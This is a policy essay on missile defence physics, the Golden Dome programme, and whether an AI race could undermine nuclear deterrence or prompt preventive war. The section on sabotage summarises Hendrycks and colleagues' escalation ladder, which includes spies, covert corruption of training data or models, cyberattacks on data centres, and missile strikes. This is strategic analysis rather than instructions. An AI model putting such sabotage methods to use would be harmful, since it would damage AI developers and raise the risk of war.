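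In the terminal phase, below about 100 kilometres, the air slows light decoys and exposes the warhead. Less than a minute remains, so an interceptor can protect only a small area around its base. The American Sprint missile of the 1960s reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds, but a large city might still have needed several batteries.

The physicists concluded that American defences would probably remain weak even against North Korea for the next 15 years. Israel's Iron Dome has a much better record, reportedly stopping 80 to 90 per cent of short-range rockets, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* warns against generalising from it. Short-range rockets are easier targets, and a city can survive the few that get through, whereas a single nuclear warhead could devastate it.

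### Why a defence in space needs thousands of interceptors

Interceptors in orbit can pass over Russia and China and attack missiles in the boost phase. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it spends nearly all its time out of range of any particular launch site.

The number of interceptors needed depends on how far each can fly before the missile's engines stop. The physicists assumed that satellites would take 65 seconds to detect a liquid-fuelled missile and work out its path, and that interceptors would fly at 4 kilometres a second. An interceptor could then reach a missile about 1,000 kilometres away, so it would cover roughly 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface. The covered areas must overlap to leave no gaps. The United States would need at least 400 interceptors to keep one always in range of a single North Korean Hwasong-15.

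The covered area grows with the square of the distance, so a missile that burns faster sharply raises the number.

| North Korean missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 (burns for 289 seconds) | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 (burns for about 170 seconds) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
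| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures assume that every interceptor works. Each interceptor can attack only once, so stopping ten missiles launched together takes ten times as many interceptors as stopping one. Other interceptors move into range after about 200 seconds, so missiles launched further apart than that do not add to the total.

This matters for retaliation because a submarine fires all its missiles from one place. Pimpale assumes it fires about one a minute, but in 1991 a Soviet submarine launched sixteen in under four minutes. If those sixteen missiles burned as fast as a Hwasong-18, a defence would need roughly 26,000 interceptors to stop them all, or 58,000 if it allowed 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

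Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, applied a similar model to Russia and China. They found that a defence against China's new silo fields would need at least several thousand interceptors under the most optimistic assumptions, and tens of thousands under less optimistic ones. A defence against Russia's large Sarmat missile might cost only about $4 billion to set up, but it would often hit the missile after most of the warheads had separated.

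AI could help by identifying launches faster. Stein and colleagues consider a delay of only 15 seconds, which would require a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system. This would cut the number of interceptors needed by about a third compared with the 45 seconds the physicists assumed for a Hwasong-18. But it would also leave no time for a person to check whether the target was a peaceful space launch.

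If AI sped up the defence, the enemy could cancel the gain by building missiles that burn for 100 seconds. The defence would then need about twice as many interceptors as it did before AI.

### The ABM Treaty and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In the late 1950s, American planners designed a defence called Nike Zeus to stop a few dozen Soviet missiles. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds. In 1967 the Johnson administration settled for a thin defence, Sentinel, meant mainly to counter China's very small force. Its smaller successor, Safeguard, protected missile silos instead of cities. Safeguard became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to close it the same year.

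The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two defended sites, and from 1974 to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. The treaty in effect kept both countries' cities vulnerable, so that neither would need more missiles to get through the other's defences.

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he hoped would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*. The initiative's researchers studied lasers, particle beams and Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put thousands of small interceptors in orbit. The United States cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

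Soviet scientists had meanwhile worked out what they called an asymmetric response. They proposed to counter the American system rather than match it, by shooting down or blinding its satellites, overwhelming the defence with more warheads and cheap unarmed missiles, and using missile engines that burned faster. Stein and colleagues report that Chinese officials adopted the same approach, and cite a 1990 American study which found that small anti-satellite weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles.

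The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began fielding ground-based interceptors in 2004, mainly to defend against North Korea. American law at first called for a defence against a "limited" attack, but Congress removed that word in 2016, which allowed for defences against Russia and China.

### Poseidon and other ways round a defence

Russia and China have developed several weapons that avoid American interceptors:

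| Weapon | How it avoids defences | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone | Travels where missile interceptors cannot reach it | Can attack only coastal targets |
| Burevestnik, a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile | Could take a long, roundabout route | Air defences can shoot down slow cruise missiles |
| Fractional orbital bombardment | Enters low orbit and comes down from an unexpected direction, such as over the South Pole | Needs a large rocket and carries less |
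| Hypersonic gliders | Manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere, below most midcourse interceptors | Are heavy, so a Sarmat carries 3 gliders instead of 16 warheads |

In 2021 China tested a glider that a rocket first sent into a partial orbit. A space-based defence could attack such a weapon while its rocket was burning. The largest rockets also stand in silos, where a first strike could destroy them.

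Poseidon is more useful to a country that fears a disarming strike. It can wait on the seabed, and its slowness hardly matters, because a weapon that arrives days after the war can still deter an attack. Pimpale considers it the least credible of these threats because nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works and an attacker could sink the submarines that carry it. President Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. Even a modest chance that a few Poseidons would survive could keep s above 4 per cent.

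### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. He later estimated the cost at $175 billion and expected the system, now called Golden Dome, to be fully working before his term ends in January 2029, according to AP (2026).

The plan has since become more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports a September speech by General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme. He said the programme would give priority to defending against attacks by rogue states and against decapitation, a surprise attack on a country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would link existing defences. The second, due by 2035, would rely on new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

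A defence against decapitation would make the American second strike more secure by protecting the people who order retaliation. Space-based interceptors, the part of Golden Dome that could weaken a Chinese or Russian second strike, are at an early stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026. Flight tests begin in 2027, when each contractor must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each contractor that succeeds and another $40 million to the first. Larger production contracts will follow only if Guetlein's office judges the system feasible.

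The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for about 70 per cent of the purchase cost. Guetlein estimates that his programme will cost $185 billion over ten years and says that outside analysts do not understand its design. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on the programme, so outside analysts cannot check how much of the difference comes from a smaller system.

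The CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit but could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Stopping ten would make little difference to an attack by China's whole force. But a Chinese Jin-class submarine carries twelve missiles, so the system might stop most of what a single surviving submarine could fire.

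Funding is now Golden Dome's most immediate problem. In July 2025 Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. The administration then asked for about $17 billion more for Golden Dome, which it hoped to get through a reconciliation bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that senators cut the request sharply in November and warned that depending on reconciliation threatened the programme. Work continues with money from the previous year, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

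### Could AI make interceptors cheaper than missiles?

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. The American Physical Society estimates it at roughly 1,000 to 1 against a space-based defence. Adding one missile to a salvo of ten costs about $20 million, while countering it takes 550 more interceptors, which cost $10 billion to $18 billion. The society acknowledges that cheap commercial launches could cut the defence's costs by a factor of ten or more.

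A first strike also improves the cost ratio for the attacker. If it destroys 95 per cent of the enemy's missiles, the enemy must build twenty more for one more to survive. Each extra surviving missile then costs the enemy $400 million, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to 1 to about 50 to 1. But the attacker must also pay for the weapons that destroy the other nineteen.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If the country leading in AI uses it to do most of its engineering, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and that country could afford to build more interceptors than its rival could build missiles.

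That example requires costs to fall by a factor of 100, but Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of about ten. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's.

Even a tenfold cut in costs is hard to get from engineering alone. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on sales and administration. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To achieve a tenfold cut, the companies would also have to reduce the cost of building and launching their rockets by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths.

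AI could lower the price of parts somewhat, because that price includes engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. But small rocket companies have high engineering costs partly because they build so few rockets. A factory making 100,000 interceptors would already spread its design costs over many units, so AI would save less on each one.

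In his longer analysis, Pimpale estimates that 100,000 space-based interceptors would cost about $20 billion, assuming each one costs $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch. Stein and colleagues found no estimate below $1.3 million per interceptor, and SpaceX charges about $4,200 per kilogram for a dedicated launch. At those prices, 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost about $550 billion, and the owner would have to replace about a fifth of them every year.

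### Factories, decoys and a rival with its own AI

AI may be able to do the design work sooner than Pimpale expected. He thought that in the early 2030s models would complete software tasks lasting several days, but the best models in late 2026 already often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Building the interceptors could still take years. He accepts that mass production depends on practical knowledge that AI may not have, and that production lines and launches would determine how fast the work could go.

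His constellation would weigh 100,000 tonnes. If SpaceX's Starship rocket can carry 100 tonnes, as the company plans, launching it would take 1,000 flights, or almost one a day for three years. Motor problems alone delayed the next American ground-based interceptor by 18 months, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026).

Ground-based interceptors would need far fewer launches into orbit, but they must deal with decoys. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price of an interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million and that each could carry tens of kill vehicles. If each of 20 warheads travelled with ten convincing decoys, the defence would face 220 objects. It would need 1,760 kill vehicles to fire eight at each object, which might be affordable at his prices. The enemy could respond by adding more decoys.

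Pimpale suggests using lasers to tell warheads from decoys. A pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, which would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. Heavier decoys would be harder to detect this way, though a missile could carry fewer of them.

His argument depends most on the assumption that the leader's costs fall while the laggard's do not. But the laggard's missiles, decoys and anti-satellite weapons also take a great deal of engineering, so AI could make them cheaper too. If both sides' weapons became ten times cheaper, the cost-exchange ratio would stay the same.

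Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months and estimates that a leader would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. A seven-month lead would leave China with equally good AI for most of that time. He expects the lead to grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and governments may guard their methods more closely. The leader could then respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce it.

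Designing faster helps less when the next step is a flight test or a new factory, and the slower side does not always need a new idea. In 1990, for example, the American physicist Richard Garwin argued that engineers could build a missile that burned for only 100 seconds by making it about 5 per cent heavier.

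## Strategic analyses of an AI race between nuclear powers

Even if AI never makes a disarming strike possible, fear that it might could change how nuclear powers behave. In an AI race, the leader is the state that is ahead and the laggard is the state that is behind. Such a race could end in war in three ways:

- The laggard attacks while it can still retaliate, because it expects the leader's AI to make its nuclear forces useless.
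- The leader waits until the laggard can no longer retaliate, then attacks or threatens to attack unless it gets what it wants.
- In a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, each side fears that the other is about to strike, and one of them fires early.

Warnings about AI and nuclear war often conflate three dangers that arise under different conditions. The state that is behind in the race needs only to believe that waiting will leave it worse off to start a preventive war. The state that is ahead needs a plan of attack that its government trusts. In a crisis, either state could fire first simply because it expects an attack and thinks that firing first would help.

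### Why a laggard would probably not start a war

In the worked example, a declining state attacked to avoid a worse bargain later. A laggard in an AI race would lose far more by attacking, because the leader's nuclear arsenal is intact and retaliation is certain. It would lose 2 from the fighting and 100 from the nuclear damage, or 102 in total. If it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, as before, war is worth 7 − 102, or −95.

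Let L be what the laggard would lose next period if a breakthrough by the leader removed its deterrent. Peace is then worth at most 1 today minus 0.9L to the laggard. It does better by going to war only if 0.9L is more than 96, so L must exceed about 107. The laggard would therefore have to consider losing its deterrent worse than the nuclear damage.

The laggard also cannot be sure that the breakthrough will work or that a war would prevent it. Each doubt raises the smallest L that would justify an attack.

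| Chance that the breakthrough works | Smallest L if war is certain to prevent it | Smallest L if war has a 50% chance of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 107 | 213 |
| 50% | 213 | 427 |
| 10% | 1,070 | 2,130 |

The laggard would lose about 110 in a disarming nuclear strike followed by conquest: 100 from the damage and 10 from losing the whole prize. War would therefore make sense only if the laggard was almost certain that the breakthrough would work, that the leader would then strike, and that war now would prevent both. A government might still set L much higher if it thought that permanent subjection, or an AI that escaped human control, would be worse than nuclear war.

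Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

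They do not rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there. The Cuban crisis is better evidence that governments will take risks than that they will attack, since Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike.

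RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might fight to secure the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for themselves, as well as to deny them to a rival. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller points out that China may not want to stop American AI research. It could let American companies do the expensive early work, copy the results through espionage, and try to put them to better use. An attack would interrupt the research China hoped to copy.

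### Sabotage instead of war

A state that is behind in an AI race has less drastic options than war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving one country control over the rest. They argue that if the project succeeds, the winner can dominate other states, and if its owner loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger.

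They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each state knows that its rivals would disable its project before completion, so none makes an open bid for dominance. An attacker could escalate in steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn which targets matter.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often.
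3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit data centres or power stations.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could escape sabotage by putting its computers underground. Building there would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders could still do damage.

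In the worked example, sabotage is more tempting than war because it becomes worthwhile at a much lower value of L. Suppose sabotage costs the laggard 1 and carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, for an expected cost of 2. If the breakthrough has a 10 per cent chance of working and sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it, sabotage is worthwhile once L exceeds about 44. War with the same chance of success is worthwhile only once L exceeds 2,130.

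But sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to end it. If successful sabotage only postpones the loss by one period, L must exceed about 440. Delay is worth more to a laggard that uses the time to hide or expand its nuclear forces.

A RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, disputes that the threat would deter anyone. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

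The lack of a threshold is also a problem for covert sabotage and weakens the analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state can wait until it has been attacked before retaliating with nuclear weapons, but it has to carry out sabotage before a breakthrough that it may not see coming. Covert sabotage is still easier to carry out than a missile campaign, so states may well attempt it even if threatening it does not stop the race.

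Karl Mueller considers how the owner of an AI project could discourage attacks on it. Protection is expensive, because the owner has to defend laboratories, chip factories, power lines and staff, and an attacker can choose whichever is weakest. Nuclear threats may deter a large missile strike but are hard to believe as an answer to a cyberattack of uncertain origin. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own AI projects may not deter a laggard, since it has less to lose. Reassurance, such as an offer to share technology, could make waiting more attractive, but rivals' suspicions change slowly.

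Some of these measures conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, but this also makes an attack easier to contemplate. Karl Mueller notes that a state might instead put them near civilians to make its threats of retaliation more believable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, regardless of who is ahead in the race.

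### Concessions without a war

If a breakthrough did remove the laggard's deterrent, the leader might not need to fight. Suppose the two are dividing something worth 10, and the leader would certainly win a war but lose 2 in fighting it. War would then be worth 8 to the leader and less than nothing to the laggard. Both would do better with a settlement that gave the leader 9 and the laggard 1, so the laggard would have little reason to resist.

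War becomes more likely if the leader expects its advantage to be temporary. It is then in the position of a declining state, even though it is ahead. If it expects to get half of the prize once the laggard has recovered its deterrent, peace is worth at most 5.5 to it. War is worth 8 − 100s, where s is the probability of retaliation, so the leader attacks if s is below 2.5 per cent. The laggard could remove this motive by giving up its weapons permanently, but it would then depend on the leader's goodwill.

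The leader's power to make demands is limited as long as the laggard can retaliate. In a 2025 essay, Fearon, whose 1995 model is the basis of the worked example, agrees with Schelling that the side willing to run more risk wins a nuclear crisis, so a weaker state can prevail if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

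Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might let a state dominate a rival without touching its nuclear forces, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys the rival's infrastructure. A rival under that much pressure could still threaten nuclear escalation, so Fearon's argument would apply. The threat would help less against many small pressures, none of them worth a nuclear risk.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that technological superiority does not guarantee political control, as the United States learned in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Those wars show how hard it is to govern a hostile country, but they are weaker evidence about whether a government would make concessions to avoid a nuclear strike it could not retaliate against.

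### Why Fearon thinks panic is unwarranted

Fearon argues that AI is very unlikely to end mutual vulnerability. If he is right, the first state to build AGI would not gain sudden military dominance, and states have little reason to race frantically or attack a rival's laboratories.

He objects to a common form of argument in which people answer each defence by imagining a new AI ability that defeats it. If a country isolates its launch computers, the AI learns to brainwash the officers. If a country gets round missile defences by smuggling bombs across the border, the AI learns to spot every smuggler. Anyone who assumes AI has unlimited abilities will find no useful policy except destroying all AI research everywhere.

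Fearon looks instead for limits that would apply to any AI. No AI can break the laws of physics, predict an attack route that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private, or collect all the information needed to forecast the course of a war. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

A threatened state would not need equally good AI to respond. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China in Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could follow. States could also hide weapons on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the rival's territory.

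Some of these responses would themselves be dangerous. If a government found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its cities, the crisis might be worse than the Cuban Missile Crisis. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a second-strike capability could be costly and risky.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani put more weight on this problem. They also think deterrence will probably hold, but only because states will keep responding to each other's advances, which amounts to an arms race. These responses can add new dangers. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Commanders who receive fewer radio messages, because an enemy might intercept them, know less about what is happening. A government that fears losing its command links may let junior officers decide when to fire. So Fearon could be right that deterrence will hold, and the world could still become more dangerous.

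### Could a lead grow faster than a rival can respond?

A threatened state could use Fearon's countermeasures if it had time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore compare how quickly the leading state turns better AI into a military advantage with how quickly its rival adapts. If the leading state is faster, the rival's forces may be vulnerable for a while, even when a countermeasure exists.

*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, offers a thought experiment about submarines. Suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The last of America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing science would already be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of the submarine's life.

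Such a speed-up would also make a small lead more valuable. Pimpale estimates that America leads China by seven months, which would equal almost six years of progress at the old rate. But the leader would still have to turn that progress into sensors deployed at sea, and a rival seven months behind could soon use the same ideas to hide its own submarines.

How much warning a rival gets depends on what the leader has to build.

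| Leader's advance | What slows the leader down | Would the rival notice? | Possible quick response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better analysis of images and signals it already collects | Testing the software and training people to use it | Probably not | Move launchers more often and add decoys |
| Malware in the command system | Getting into isolated networks | Only if it finds the malware | Use backup links and give commanders standing orders |
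| Tracking every submarine | Building sensors, drones and attack submarines | Mostly | Keep submarines in defended waters |
| Missile defence in space | Factories and rocket launches | Yes | Add warheads and decoys |

Winter-Levy is most concerned about the first kind of advance, because a leader could make it in secret with data it already has. But an attacker has to be ready to counter every part of its rival's force at once, so it can't strike until its slowest programme is ready. That programme is also likely to be one of the most visible.

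China could disperse its launchers or mount warheads on its missiles much faster than it could build more weapons, so a long period of vulnerability is unlikely for China and even less likely for Russia, unless the country leading in AI finds a hidden flaw in their command systems. States that rely on a few launchers of a single type are more exposed.

A rival can adapt only to a danger it knows about. The Soviet navy seems to have learned partly from a spy how well Americans could track its submarines. Espionage could shorten an AI lead in the same way, but no government can count on having a spy in the right place.

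### Would a leader trust a plan that nobody can test?

Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials said an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the system firmly enough to start a nuclear war.

Suppose the system calculates that a strike would leave a 1 per cent chance of retaliation. If the system is right, s is well below the 4 per cent threshold. But if the president thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that decoys have fooled it, in which case China would retaliate, s is about 11 per cent. The president would have to be about 97 per cent sure that the system was right for s to fall below 4 per cent.

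That much confidence seems hard to gain, since peacetime tracking cannot show how the system would cope with wartime deception. Malware is just as hard to test, because trying it on the real command network might look like the start of a war. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success for a plan with thousands of uncertain steps.

Some leaders would accept a higher risk. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing American policy of damage limitation, whose supporters see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

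Leaders may also trust machines too much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) writes that people often expect too much of a new technology at first, trust it too little after some failures, and adjust their expectations to its performance only with experience. He cites experiments in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. This was because they missed events that the aid missed and followed its advice even when their training and instruments contradicted it.

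Nobody can gain experience of disarming strikes, so leaders may never learn how much to trust a plan for one. A president might also trust an AI's plan because the AI had been right about hundreds of other military questions, although that record would be weak evidence that it was right about an enemy's wartime decoys.

The difficulty of testing thus restrains a cautious leader strongly but an overconfident one only weakly. It does little to reassure the laggard, which cannot know how much its rival trusts the plan. The leader needs near certainty before it attacks, but suspicion alone is enough for the laggard to build more missiles or prepare to fire them sooner.

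### Fear in a crisis

Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch.

Suppose a government would lose 110 units if the enemy launched a disarming strike, 102 if it fired first and the enemy retaliated in full, and nothing if neither side attacked. It should fire first only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 93 per cent. If firing first would destroy enough enemy weapons to reduce its loss to 60, the threshold falls to 55 per cent. Technology that limits damage can therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if neither side can completely disarm the other.

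A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack may also use AI in riskier ways. Horowitz expects states with secure forces to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, because they gain little from risky automation. A state that fears losing its forces in minutes has more reason to automate its warning system, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles or let local commanders launch. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons also fits this pattern, though he links it to Russia's weakness in conventional forces.

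Relying on automated warning systems was dangerous long before modern AI. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on.

Horowitz also sees reasons why states might avoid these mistakes. Armed forces want reliable weapons, and leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear war. Faster detection could also give a president more time to think. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to say which effect will be stronger. Still, Cold War history offers some support for his link between insecurity and risky automation. Grechko, who doubted that the Soviet Union could retaliate after a nuclear attack, wanted to launch on warning, and the Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system designed to pass on a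 launch order if the leadership was dead.

If Horowitz is right, the leading country can make itself less safe by threatening its rival's forces. Better American tracking of Chinese launchers, for example, might lead China to keep its missiles ready to fire at shorter notice. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping this promise, and a government will find it hardest to keep when it fears it has only minutes to respond.

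### Does a faster race add danger?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps give opposite answers in their essays. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself. Companies and governments that fear losing will do less testing and take more risks with security. Nuclear rivals had years to develop hotlines and other ways to manage crises, but AI could change the military balance within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent might feel it had to strike before checking its information. Automated forces could also escalate a clash before people understood what was happening.

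Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got. She points to the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. A quicker transition would shorten this period. She also hopes that AGI could help governments see how a rival would interpret their actions, which might prevent some wars caused by misunderstanding.

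Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress through published tests, computing power and similar signs. If they can't, a faster race would give them less time to correct mistakes. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast.

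Openness would help most if the laggard's fears were exaggerated, as American fears of an Iraqi bomb were in 2003. But if the leader really is increasing its lead, openness shows the laggard how little time it has left. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely in that situation.

The signs that Kreps has in mind may also not reveal the capabilities that matter most for nuclear deterrence. A government can estimate how many chips its rival has without learning whether the rival's software can find the government's own mobile launchers.
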